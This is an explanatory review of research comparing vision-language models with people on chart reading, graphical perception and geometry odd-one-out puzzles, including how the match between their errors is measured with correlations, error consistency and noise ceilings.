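# Vision-language models as computational models of human visual and mathematical reasoning

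## The proposal and how a match with people is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that processes images and text together. Most VLMs respond in text, for example when asked which year in a bar chart had the highest sales. Engineers built them for practical jobs such as describing photographs and reading documents, but some cognitive scientists now propose that they might also serve as working models of how people reason about charts, shapes, quantities and diagrams. To test the idea, they give people and VLMs the same problems and compare which ones each gets right and what mistakes each makes. Some studies also check whether the problems that take people longest are the ones for which the model produces the longest intermediate working.

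### From image to written answer

LLaVA-1.5, an openly available VLM, has a typical design. It connects an existing vision encoder, taken from CLIP, a system trained on images paired with captions, to an existing language model, Vicuna, which comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The encoder divides an image 336 pixels on a side into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. A small network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image vectors and the words of the question as a single sequence and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of the likelier ones.

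This design affects any comparison with people. The language model receives the image only as the encoder's vectors, so if the encoder loses a detail, such as whether two thin lines cross, later reasoning cannot recover it. And because tokens are chosen partly at random, a model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore put each item to a model several times, often ten, and record the share of correct answers.

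CLIP by itself is an older kind of VLM that does not generate text. It places images and captions in one shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". To get a decision from it, a researcher has to measure which caption or other image lies nearest to a given image.

### What a cognitive model is, and why a VLM might be one

A cognitive model is a computational system that takes the inputs a person takes, reproduces the person's behaviour, and helps to predict and explain it. Researchers built such models long before VLMs. The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences describes the classic version, the symbolic cognitive model, as a theory in the form of a working computer program. The program performs a task, and researchers treat its behaviour as predictions to check against data from people. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational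 neuroscience*, write that programs of this sort led to the shift from cognitive psychology to cognitive science, and that by the 1980s researchers were using human data to choose between rival programs.

*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) lists testable predictions and the removal of ambiguity among the reasons to write a theory as a program. A theory might say, for example, that people compare two bars in a chart by "judging the difference in height". To write it as a program, someone has to decide whether the reader first estimates each height separately, how large the error in each estimate is, and what happens when the bars are far apart. Each decision changes which charts the program will get wrong.

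Graph reading shows how far this approach had got before VLMs. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes graph reading as several processes working together: rapid perception guided by a schema (knowledge of how that type of graph is laid out), explicit arithmetic within the limits of working memory, and interpretation that prior knowledge may influence. Psychologists had theories of these processes, such as Steven Pinker's 1990 theory of graph comprehension, but according to Verma and colleagues, the classical accounts either did not spell out their steps as computations or were based on a narrow range of graphs. A theory with either limitation cannot predict how a person would answer a question about an unfamiliar chart, such as one from a news site.

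Verma and colleagues propose vision-language models (VLMs) as candidate models of how people read charts, because a VLM can at least attempt the whole task, from pixels to answer, on nearly any chart. They say "candidate" because they think whether VLMs are useful to science depends on how well their pattern of responses approximates people's, which correct answers alone do not establish. For example, a calculator and a ten-year-old may both answer that 17 × 24 is 408, but the child will sometimes forget to carry a digit, and those mistakes are evidence of how the child multiplies. We would learn very little about the child's method from the calculator, however accurate it is.

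The psychologists Frank and Goodman make the general case in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* (2025). They write that psychologists have long used AI models as theoretical tools, but that the current generation is "stimulus-computable", meaning that it can operate on much the same material that people do. With many earlier models, a researcher had to translate the problem first, for instance by typing in the heights of the bars in a chart, which meant the researcher was doing part of the work under study.

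However, Frank and Goodman require that cognitive models learn from a human-scale amount of data and then be tested in careful experiments. The VLMs in most comparisons with people do not meet this condition, because they are general-purpose systems trained on enormous collections of text and images. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEVANTE-bench* that purely linguistic systems are trained on far more language than any person hears and far less of everything else. Adding images corrects part of that imbalance, and researchers have begun to train VLMs on recordings of what people see. Tan and colleagues also prefer VLMs for the more practical reason that most experiments with children use pictures and words together.

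A drawback of using VLMs as models of human reasoning is that they are hard to interpret. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) divides existing models into interpretable ones limited to a single type of experiment and large predictive ones that cover many types but remain black boxes. VLMs belong to the second group. The paper also introduces CORE, a small model meant to be both broad and interpretable, but CORE takes written transcripts of experiments as input, so it is not a direct alternative to VLMs on problems that consist of pictures.

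### The precedent in vision science

Vision scientists had already tried the same approach. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, beat its competitors at recognising objects in photographs. About a year later, as Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units inside networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as real neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system in monkeys and humans. They predicted each recorded neuron's response as a weighted sum of the responses of units in the network, then tested the prediction on images not used to set the weights. The network had been trained only to name objects, without any brain data, and the objects in the test belonged to different categories from those in its training set.

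A network trained directly to predict the neurons did worse than one trained only to recognise objects. Much of the later optimism came from that result, which suggested that the demands of the task explain why this part of the brain is organised as it is, and that engineers who built better object recognisers would also produce better models of the brain. By 2016 researchers in this line of work had three requirements for a model of sensory cortex. It should accept any image, its parts should correspond to identifiable parts of the visual system, and it should predict the response to each image. Frank and Goodman's term "stimulus-computable" extends the first requirement from models of seeing to models of thinking. Studies that compare VLMs with people on charts and puzzles mostly keep the first and third requirements, but they predict people's answers instead of neural responses and drop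 the second requirement.

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also agreed better with people's decisions, and their errors became more like people's. Then the trend reversed. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared them with recordings from neurons in monkeys. The match with the neurons improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to roughly 70%, where networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and declined at higher accuracies. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on one version of ImageNet, matched the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.

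The same happened with the parts of an image on which a decision depends. Linsley's group had asked people to mark the regions that identify an object. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in those maps, while more accurate networks relied increasingly on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When the group trained networks to rely on the regions people had marked, the match with both human decisions and monkey neurons improved, so they do not conclude that neural networks are the wrong tool. They conclude that greater accuracy no longer brings a closer match by itself, which bears directly on VLMs because their accuracy has risen very fast.

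Some evidence also favours adding language. Zhang and colleagues trained monkeys to sort images by a wide range of rules and compared monkeys, people and neural networks across all the tasks. According to *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on the experiments, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while the people were closer to networks trained to match images with language. CLIP is a network of the second type. However, sorting pictures into categories is a fairly different task from reading a graph.

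In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva (2026) raises the concern that engineers designed these systems to solve practical problems, not to explain the brain. She proposes treating them as biologists treat fruit flies, as organisms to perturb and alter. Anyone who wants to use an off-the-shelf VLM as a cognitive model would need to measure how well it matches people each time.

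### Three levels of comparison

Researchers use "match" to mean how closely a model's behaviour follows people's on the same task. Many papers call this "alignment", but in AI safety that word means giving a system the right goals, so Tan and colleagues add a footnote to distinguish the two senses. Studies measure the match at three levels of detail, and an invented test shows why the choice of level matters. The test has five items about charts, some asking the reader to find a value and others to compare two values. Two models each solve three items, but model A solves the three that people find easiest and model B solves the three that people find hardest.

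| Item | Kind of question | People correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find a value | 90% | right | wrong |
| 2 | compare values | 80% | right | wrong |
| 3 | compare values | 60% | right | right |
| 4 | compare values | 40% | wrong | right |
| 5 | find a value | 20% | wrong | right |

Overall accuracy is the coarsest level of comparison. Both models score 60% and people average 58%, so all three are nearly equal on this measure.

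An accuracy profile is the pattern of accuracy across kinds of problem. On "find a value" questions, people average 55% and both models score 50%. On "compare values" questions, people average 60% and both models score 67%. Both models, like people, do worse on "find a value" questions. Because the two models have identical profiles, the profile does no better here than overall accuracy at telling them apart. Each kind of question contains both easy and hard items, and the averages hide those differences.

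An error pattern is the share of correct answers on each single item, listed across all items of a test. For people the list is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. For model A it is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and for model B it is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The usual way to compare two such lists is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from +1, when they rise and fall together perfectly, through 0, when they have no linear relation, to −1, when one rises as the other falls. The calculation takes each score's distance from the average of its own list, multiplies the paired distances and adds up the products. It then divides that sum by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squared distances:

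r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For people and model A, the numerator is 0.56 and the denominator is 0.63, so r is about 0.89. For people and model B, the numerator is −0.54 and r is about −0.86. The items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for model A, but they tend to be easy for model B. A study that compared only accuracy, or even accuracy and profiles, would have missed this difference.

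Even model A falls short of 1, because on each item it is always right or always wrong, while people are right some fraction of the time. No model that answers this way could do better than 0.89 on these five items. Repeated runs help because they can give a model intermediate scores like people's, such as 0.6 for an item it solves on six runs out of ten.

Some researchers apply the comparison to individual decisions, without averaging over people first. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from the fact that two accurate observers will agree on most items by luck alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the items. "Error consistency" measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that share, as a fraction of the most by which it could:

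κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Models A and B from the example should agree on 52% of items by chance. They agree on 20%, so κ is (0.20 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about −0.67.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen object-recognition networks and to people who had seen the same images for a fifth of a second. The images included line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more closely. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the combined pictures. The correlations from the same period that Linsley and colleagues cite suggest a closer match. Part of the difference may come from the method, since some earlier measures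 automatically gave more accurate systems higher consistency.

Both approaches need errors to work with. If a model solved all five items in the invented test, its list would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, every distance from the average would be zero, and the correlation would be undefined. Two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree on about 90% of items by chance, which leaves little room to detect agreement beyond chance. This is called a ceiling effect, and it becomes more of a problem as VLMs improve. One way around it is to choose harder items. Where a model still makes some errors, a study can also record which wrong answers people and models choose, since two systems that both miss a question may choose the same wrong answer or different ones. Tan and colleagues compare models with children in this way.

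### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.45 between a VLM's error pattern and people's could be poor or excellent, depending on how reliable the human data are. If only a few people answered each item, chance has a large effect on their scores, and a second group of equally skilled people would not reproduce them exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with the human data that any model could be expected to reach, given that reliability.

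The standard estimate needs only the human answers:

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. Work out the error pattern of each half separately, that is, the share of correct answers on every item.
3. Correlate the two patterns. Call the result r, and say it comes to 0.80.
4. Correct for the fact that each half contains only half the people and is therefore noisier than the full group. The Spearman-Brown formula does this: 2r / (1 + r). Here it gives 1.60 / 1.80, or about 0.89.
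5. Repeat with many different random halves, to see how much the estimate moves.

The VLM's 0.45 is about half of the 0.89 ceiling, but it would be nearly as good as the data allow if the ceiling were 0.50. The ceiling depends heavily on how many people answered each item. In the data that Verma and colleagues assembled, the estimated ceiling was 1.00 for two tests taken by 1,135 people and 0.89 for a test in which ten people answered each item. They compared eight VLMs with such ceilings on six tests of chart reading, and every model fell well short.

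The corrected figure estimates how well a second group of people, as large as the first, would agree with the first group. A model that matched the true difficulty of every item, with no noise of its own, could score slightly higher, up to the square root of the figure (about 0.94 for a figure of 0.89). The difference matters only for a model that comes close to the ceiling.

Another way to find the limit is to train a flexible neural network on a very large amount of human behaviour and measure how well it predicts that behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a planning study in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the game 4-in-a-row. They used the networks' predictions as a noise ceiling, and comparing an existing cognitive model of the game with that ceiling exposed systematic failures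 that were not apparent in the raw data. Comparisons of VLMs with people on visual reasoning rarely have that much data and mostly estimate the limit from split halves.

### Linking hypotheses

All of these measures depend on a linking hypothesis, a stated assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes four common ones. The most direct is prompting, which gives the model the same instructions and options as the participants and treats its answer as a participant's answer. This assumes that repeated runs of one model can stand in for many different people, and the wording of the prompt can change the result. Similarity-based links use the distances between items in the model's internal space, so people should find it hard to tell apart two quantities whose vectors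 lie close together. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token, can stand for response time. A continuation with a probability of 1 in 100 (about 6.6 bits) should then take people longer to process than one with a probability of 1 in 2 (1 bit). The newest link uses reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer, and predicts more of them on problems that take people longer. A fit that looks strong under one link may weaken or vanish under another, so Shah and colleagues treat a match as a property of the model and the link together.

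## Reading charts and graphs

Verma and colleagues compiled CHART-6, a suite of six existing tests with 851 items in all. Each item pairs a chart with a question, such as roughly what share of the cost of room service in Seattle a sandwich accounts for. They prompted eight VLMs with every item ten times and compared the answers with those of nearly 4,000 people, all but 50 of whom had taken part in earlier studies.

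The strongest of the eight was GPT-4V, a proprietary OpenAI model that the researchers ran in April and May 2024. The other seven were open models: two sizes each of BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, the larger LLaVA-1.6, and the very small Pix2Struct and MatCha, with 0.3 billion parameters each. The researchers tried several settings for how randomly each model picks its words and kept those that gave the highest accuracy on one of the six tests, so nothing in the set-up pushed a model towards people's mistakes.

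### The six tests

Three of the tests require an exact answer, mostly a choice from a short list:

- GGR, which takes its name from its designers Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, has 13 items on eight simple charts. The questions run from reading off a value to judging what lies beyond the data.
- VLAT, the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, has 53 items on 12 types of chart, from line charts to treemaps (nested rectangles whose areas stand for quantities). The same 1,135 people took GGR and VLAT.
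- CALVI, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations, has 60 items, and 45 of them use charts with a misleading design. Each of 497 people answered 30 items.

The other three ask for a number and accept anything within 5% of the true value:

- HOLF, from the initials of its designers, pairs 64 bar charts with six questions each, which makes 384 items. Each of 531 people answered eight.
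- HOLF-Multi adds line charts and scatter plots to the bars. It has 216 items, and each of 1,743 people answered eight.
- ChartQA-Human is a sample of 125 items from ChartQA, a benchmark that AI developers use routinely, with charts from sources such as Statista and Pew Research. Verma and colleagues recruited 50 people for it, who answered 25 items each.

HOLF and ChartQA-Human have only ten or eleven human answers per item, so their noise ceilings are lower than those of the other four tests.

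### Charts that mislead people

CALVI matters despite its small size because its designers expected many people to fail it. Its misleading charts use tricks such as an unsuitable scale range or an inverted axis. If the vertical axis has its high values at the bottom, a line that climbs on the page represents falling numbers. A reader who goes by the line's shape without checking the axis labels will get the trend backwards.

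A VLM used as an assistant should read all of these charts correctly, but one used as a cognitive model should misread the charts that people misread. Ideally it would also choose the same wrong option, since a model that merely guesses will get misleading items wrong as well.

Pix2Struct's results show how easily an accuracy score can hide this difference. On the items where it gave a usable answer, its accuracy was within one percentage point of people's on misleading charts but 42 points lower on ordinary ones. Misleading designs therefore lowered people's accuracy by 41 points more than they lowered Pix2Struct's. The similar scores on misleading charts are not evidence that the model was fooled in the way people are, because people's accuracy had fallen to the level of a weak chart reader. There were also so few items that the model's accuracy on misleading charts could be anywhere from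 28 points below people's to 22 points above.

### Answers in the wrong format

The VLMs often did not simply pick one of the options in a multiple-choice question. The two LLaVA-1.5 models, for example, frequently repeated the whole question in their answers. Verma and colleagues used another model, GPT-4, to extract the intended answer from each response, and they counted a response as valid only if the extracted answer matched one of the options or contained a single number.

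No model always gave valid responses. MatCha had the highest share, 83%, and LLaVA-1.6 the lowest, 32%. It is unclear how to score invalid responses, because they may mean that the model cannot answer the question or only that it cannot follow the format, which is little evidence of how it reads charts. So the researchers calculated accuracy in two ways. The upper bound leaves invalid responses out, and the lower bound counts them as wrong. A model with 60 valid responses out of 100, of which 45 are correct, would have an upper bound of 75% and a lower bound of 45%.

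The effect of excluding invalid responses is hard to establish because the paper's wording and numbers disagree. Verma and colleagues write that excluding them raised scores to some degree on the numerical tests and more modestly on the multiple-choice tests. But they report an increase of 0.041 on the numerical tests and 0.12, about three times as much, on the multiple-choice tests.

GPT-4V's results suggest that the wording is right and the two figures were swapped. When invalid responses count as wrong, its deficit against people grows from 6 to 26 points on ChartQA-Human and from 7 to 14 on HOLF-Multi. On the multiple-choice tests, the deficit grows only from 56 to 58 points on GGR and doesn't change on VLAT.

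Even the upper bound holds only under an assumption. If a model tends to produce valid answers on items it finds easy, accuracy on the remaining items overstates its ability, but this isn't so if the format makes it fail on items it could have solved.

### Accuracy and errors compared

The table shows the best model's accuracy minus people's, in percentage points, and the closest any model came to people's error pattern. GPT-4V is the best model in both accuracy columns, except that Pix2Struct leads on CALVI when only valid answers count.

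| Test | Accuracy gap, valid answers only | Accuracy gap, all answers | Closest error pattern, valid answers only | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | −56 | −58 | 0.21 (GPT-4V) | 1.00 |
| VLAT | −12 | −12 | 0.32 (LLaVA-1.5, 13B) | 1.00 |
| CALVI | −23 | −37 | 0.51 (Pix2Struct) | 0.99 |
| HOLF | −14 | −37 | 0.42 (LLaVA-1.6) | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | −7 | −14 | 0.63 (GPT-4V) | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human | −6 | −26 | 0.43 (GPT-4V) | 0.89 |

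The confidence intervals include zero for VLAT, and for ChartQA-Human when only valid answers are counted, so GPT-4V may have been about as accurate as people on those tests. The accuracy figures for HOLF need care because the estimate of −14 lies outside its published interval (−25 to −15), and the estimate of −37 has the same interval as the −37 for CALVI, which looks like a copying error.

GPT-4V's pattern of accuracy looked fairly similar to people's. Verma and colleagues sorted the items into three kinds of task: finding a value, doing arithmetic on several values, and drawing a statistical inference such as the strength of a trend. GPT-4V's accuracy across these tasks correlated with people's at 0.94. The reported p-value (0.005) matches a correlation over only six points, presumably the three tasks in each of two answer formats. With so few points, one or two obvious differences in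 difficulty can produce a very high correlation. Across types of graph, the correlation was 0.40, which would turn up by chance about one time in eleven.

The match with people was much weaker on single items. GPT-4V's highest correlation, 0.63 on HOLF-Multi, means that its error pattern accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in how hard the items are for people, although nearly all of that variation could in principle be explained. On GGR the share is about 4%. With invalid answers counted as wrong, GPT-4V was the closest model to people on all six tests, but its correlations ranged only from 0.21 to 0.55. As in the invented five-item test, the model's profile looked human-like even though its errors on single items differed from people's.

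Verma and colleagues conclude that none of the eight models yet resembles people closely enough to serve as a cognitive model of chart reading. That conclusion is limited because the models are old by the standards of the field and CHART-6 is not a controlled comparison. Different teams wrote its tests for different purposes, so chart type, topic, wording and answer format all change together from one test to the next. A low score on stacked bars, for example, may have little to do with the stacking.

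### Judging lengths, angles and areas

Simpler charts allow much tighter control. In 1984 the statisticians Cleveland and McGill showed people charts with two marked elements and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Accuracy depended on what the reader had to judge, such as the position of a bar's end, the length of a segment or the angle of a pie slice. Heer and Bostock repeated the experiment online in 2010 and added judgements of area.

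Guo, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Graphical Perception in Data Visualization through Zero-shot Prompting of Vision-Language Models*, rebuilt seven of these tasks for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They followed Cleveland and McGill's formula for the ten values to be compared:

sᵢ = 10 × 10^((i − 1)/12), for i = 1 to 10

The charts use ten values from 10 to about 56, each about 21% larger than the one before. Ten values make 45 different pairs, and 45 pairs in seven tasks make 315 charts. For each chart, the researchers asked which of two marked elements, A or B, was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger. They then ranked the seven tasks by difficulty for the model and for people, and correlated the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, like r.

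With the standard charts and the plainest prompt, ρ was 0.90. Small changes to the charts destroyed the match:

| Charts | Prompt | Correct on "which is smaller" | Match with people's ranking (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, only the two marked elements coloured | plain | 81% | 0.90 |
| All elements coloured | plain | 66% | 0.18 |
| No elements coloured | plain | 47% | 0.19 |
| Standard | names the colours, asks for an explanation | 87% | 0.84 |
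| Standard, labels A and B swapped | names the colours, asks for an explanation | 85% | 0.19 |

The last two rows are the most troubling for anyone using the model as a stand-in for readers. Swapping the letters left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the match from 0.84 to 0.19, mainly because the model became nearly perfect at comparing areas, which had been one of its weaker tasks. It would be odd if people also found areas easier to compare with the letters swapped, though Guo and colleagues did not test people on the altered charts. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported at a conference, in *Graphical Perception*, that studies were under way to find out whether people share the model's sensitivities.

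The 0.90 also depends on a doubtful comparison between two different measures. The human ranking comes from errors in estimating percentages, while the model's comes from its accuracy at saying which element is smaller. When Guo and colleagues compared the percentage estimates of both, the match disappeared. People were reliably better at some tasks than others, but GPT-4o-mini's errors did not differ reliably between tasks.

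Training a model specifically for such judgements does not necessarily help. *Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned on elementary tasks of this kind. On a logarithmic scale of error, where lower is better, people scored 3.22 for angles, 3.64 for areas and 5.18 for volumes, while the fine-tuned models scored 5.01, 10.09 and 8.63. The models did worse than people on all three and, unlike people, did worse on areas than on volumes.

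### What newer models score

Models have become much more accurate at reading charts since GPT-4V. When CharXiv, a benchmark of 2,323 charts from scientific papers, appeared in 2024, the best model answered 47% of its reasoning questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for people. In 2026 the company Mercor listed scores of 92% to 95% on the original benchmark for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max. These scores may not cover the same mix of questions as the human score, so the two are only roughly comparable. The same four models scored about 83% on Mercor's extended version of the benchmark. The newer questions may be harder, or the models may have learned something about the public ones in training.

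Models still make errors on harder charts. On *ChartMuseum*, a 2025 benchmark of 1,162 questions about real-world charts, people scored 93% and the best model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. Chartography, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, uses specialist graphics such as survival curves from medical trials and candlestick charts used by financial traders. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% on it, GPT-6 Astra 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

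These scores do not show whether the newer models fail on the questions that people find hard. Verma and colleagues mention in their revised paper that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 have not yet been compared with people. Other researchers have repeated the comparison on one of the six tests, VLAT, with other 2026 models.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, gave the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) to 15 models and shuffled the answer options 120 times per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 94.9% and GPT-5.5 80.1%, while people in the original VLAT study averaged 65.5%. VLAT already has a ceiling effect for the strongest models.

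Claude Sonnet 4.6 still makes enough mistakes on the VLAT for its errors to be compared with people's. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) ran the model ten times on each item and compared the results with those of the 191 people in the original study. The model averaged 69% and people averaged 65%, and the model's ranking of items by difficulty correlated with people's at 0.44. GPT-4V's error pattern on the same test had correlated with people's at 0.38 when all answers counted. These figures are only roughly comparable because they use different kinds of correlation and different groups of people. They suggest that the match with people's errors hardly improved, even though GPT-4V scored 12 points below people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4 points above.

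Much of the mismatch between people and the model comes from one kind of question, finding clusters in data. Panda gives average scores for eight kinds of task, pooled over runs with the chart image and runs with a written description of it. The model did better than people on seven of them, but on finding clusters it scored 33% and people scored 74%. The published averages for people and the model correlate at about 0.44 across all eight kinds of task and at about 0.92 without the cluster questions. Removing one kind of task can change the correlation this much because there are only eight.

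Lee and colleagues gave the same model the same test and got 89%, 20 points higher than Panda's result. They used different instructions, set the model to its least random mode and let it skip questions. It is unclear which difference matters most, but a cognitive model is hard to compare with anything if its score changes by 20 points with the procedure.

Panda also instructed the model to answer as someone who rarely sees a chart, as a moderately experienced reader or as an expert. It scored 75% as a novice, the same as it did as an expert and higher than it did with no role. Its match with people's difficulty ranking fell to between 0.23 and 0.31. Telling a strong model to play a weaker reader does not seem to be a good way to model how such readers go wrong.

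### When the chart contradicts the facts

A model may answer a VLAT question correctly without using the chart. VLAT's charts use real data, so a model may already know the answer from its training text, such as which of two countries has more people. The test's questions may also have been in the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore tested the models on a second version, reVLAT, with randomised values in the charts. Most models scored lower on it. GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 66%, for example, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 93%.

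They then wrote a third version, CVLAT, whose 48 questions use charts that contradict well-known facts. In an illustration from their paper, a bubble chart swaps the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, and the question is which planet has the larger diameter. Someone who reads the chart will pick Mars, while someone who relies on memory will pick Jupiter, so the answer shows which source they used. An ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish the two.

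All thirty people who took CVLAT without any warning about the charts mostly chose the chart's answer over the factual one. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the chart's answer 91% of the time and the factual one 6% of the time, while GPT-5.5 chose them 49% and 38% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B and Grok 4.20 chose the factual answer more often than the chart's.

Some of that could be poor eyesight, so to speak, since a model that cannot read the chart has little choice but to fall back on what it knows. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeated the questions with neutral labels in place of the real names, and separately with no chart at all. They divided the rate of chart-based answers by the rate on the neutral charts (V), and the rate of factual answers by the rate without a chart (F), after correcting for guessing. The index they report is then

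(V − F) / (V + F)

averaged over questions. It runs from −1 for a model that always follows its prior knowledge to +1 for one that always follows the chart. Every person scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached +0.89, Claude Opus 4.7 +0.67 and GPT-5.5 +0.25, while Grok 4.20 came out at −0.59. Explicit instructions to trust the chart moved most of the models in that direction, but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.5.

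This result is more useful for cognitive modelling than a higher VLAT score. People's expectations sometimes affect what they see in a graph, but on these items people overwhelmingly answered from the chart. A model that answers from memory skips the process it is supposed to model. Nine of the 15 models favoured the chart, as people do, though for five of those the uncertainty interval includes zero.

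### How newer models go wrong

When models misread charts, some of their mistakes resemble those people make. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 309 wrong answers to reVLAT questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL, along with the reasons the models gave. They sorted the errors using a scheme from an earlier study of 120 people. Many errors fitted categories that also apply to people, such as misunderstanding the question, misreading a value or confusing two shades in a colour scale. Charts made of coloured segments, such as pies and stacked bars, were the hardest for all four models.

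Two groups of errors had no counterpart in the human scheme. In one, the model reads the values correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. In the other, it contradicts itself or changes its answer when the options are reordered. Claude Sonnet 4 made several of these errors on a bar-chart question about how many Asian countries have slower internet than South Korea. It read South Korea's speed as 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries, including China and Vietnam, both of which it read as 16.8. It then gave the total as 11. The correct answer is 8, which is also the number of listed values below 14.5.

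Adults who have written down the right numbers and have time to look at them rarely call 16.8 smaller than 14.5. Errors of this type are a plausible reason why the error patterns of people and models differ even when their accuracy is similar. People could still make such errors, and their absence from a scheme built on 120 people does not rule this out. A model's explanations may also be a poor guide to how it arrived at its answer.

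Misleading chart designs still deceive newer models. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, built 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but the second has exactly one deceptive change, such as an inverted axis or a pie drawn in perspective. CALVI also has ordinary and misleading items, but they are not paired this way, so it cannot separate the effect of the deceptive design from general difficulty with the chart. In one pair showing a moderate rise, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the ordinary line chart correctly but reported a moderate decrease when the axis was inverted. All ten models tested were vulnerable, especially to altered axes, unsuitable chart types and misleading colours. Extracting the chart's structure before answering reduced the effect for most of them.

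That procedure makes for a better assistant but possibly a worse model of a hurried newspaper reader. Mahbub and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know whether the designs that mislead VLMs most also mislead people most. Their questions follow a format that Lauer and colleagues had already used with human readers, so the same 800 pairs could be given to people with little change.

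## Geometric concepts in odd-one-out puzzles

In *Core Knowledge of geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2006) designed a set of puzzles to find out which geometric ideas people have without any teaching. Unlike most chart tests, the puzzles require neither schooling nor questions in words. Each puzzle shows six images, five of which share a geometric property, and the participant points to the one that lacks it. In the trapezoid puzzle, five images show trapezoids and the sixth shows some other four-sided figure. Its size and tilt fall within the range of the other five, so participants can't identify it by either.

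The set has 45 slides. The first two are for practice, and the odd image in them differs in colour or orientation. The other 43 each cover a different concept, and the concepts fall into seven classes.

### Villagers, children and adults

In 2004 and 2005 Pierre Pica, one of the researchers, took the puzzles to the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon. Most of his participants had little or no schooling and no rulers, compasses or maps, and their language has few words for geometry. He asked 14 children and 30 adults to point to the "weird" or "ugly" image. They were right 66.8% of the time, when guessing would give 16.7%, and they beat chance on 39 of the 45 slides. (Some later papers give this as 39 of 43 concepts, which seems to count the practice slides among the successes but not in the total.)

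American children scored about the same as the Mundurucu, and American adults scored higher. More importantly for comparisons with models, the groups found the same puzzles hard. Across the puzzles, scores correlated at about 0.79 between the two groups of children and about 0.70 between the two groups of adults.

In *Development of Sensitivity to Geometry in Visual Forms*, Izard and Spelke (2009) extended the test to 48 American children aged three to five and to 400 people aged 6 to 51. Twenty-six of the young children took a shorter version without 12 of the hardest puzzles. The table gives the young children's accuracy in each class, averaged from the paper's scores for individual puzzles.

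| Class | Puzzles | Example of a property | Children aged 3–5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | 4 | the figure is closed | 50% |
| Euclidean geometry | 8 | the lines are parallel | 54% |
| Geometrical figures | 9 | the figure is a square | 45% |
| Symmetrical figures | 3 | the figure has a vertical axis of symmetry | 19% |
| Chiral figures | 4 | the figure is not a mirror image of the others | 36% |
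| Metric properties | 7 | the dot is at the centre of the circle | 38% |
| Geometrical transformations | 8 | one shape is a shifted copy of the other | 23% |

Accuracy rose with age and reached the adult level at about 12, before American pupils start formal geometry in high school. The puzzles' order of difficulty hardly changed from preschool to adulthood.

Much of the difficulty comes from sense, the geometric property that distinguishes a shape from its mirror image, as with the letters b and d. Young children did well on the two mirror-image puzzles in which all the figures had the same orientation (57% and 72%). When the figures were also turned by different amounts, their scores fell to 10% and 5%, below chance. In a more controlled experiment with L-shaped figures, children of every age could pick out the figure with a different length or angle, but only adults could pick out the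 one with a different sense.

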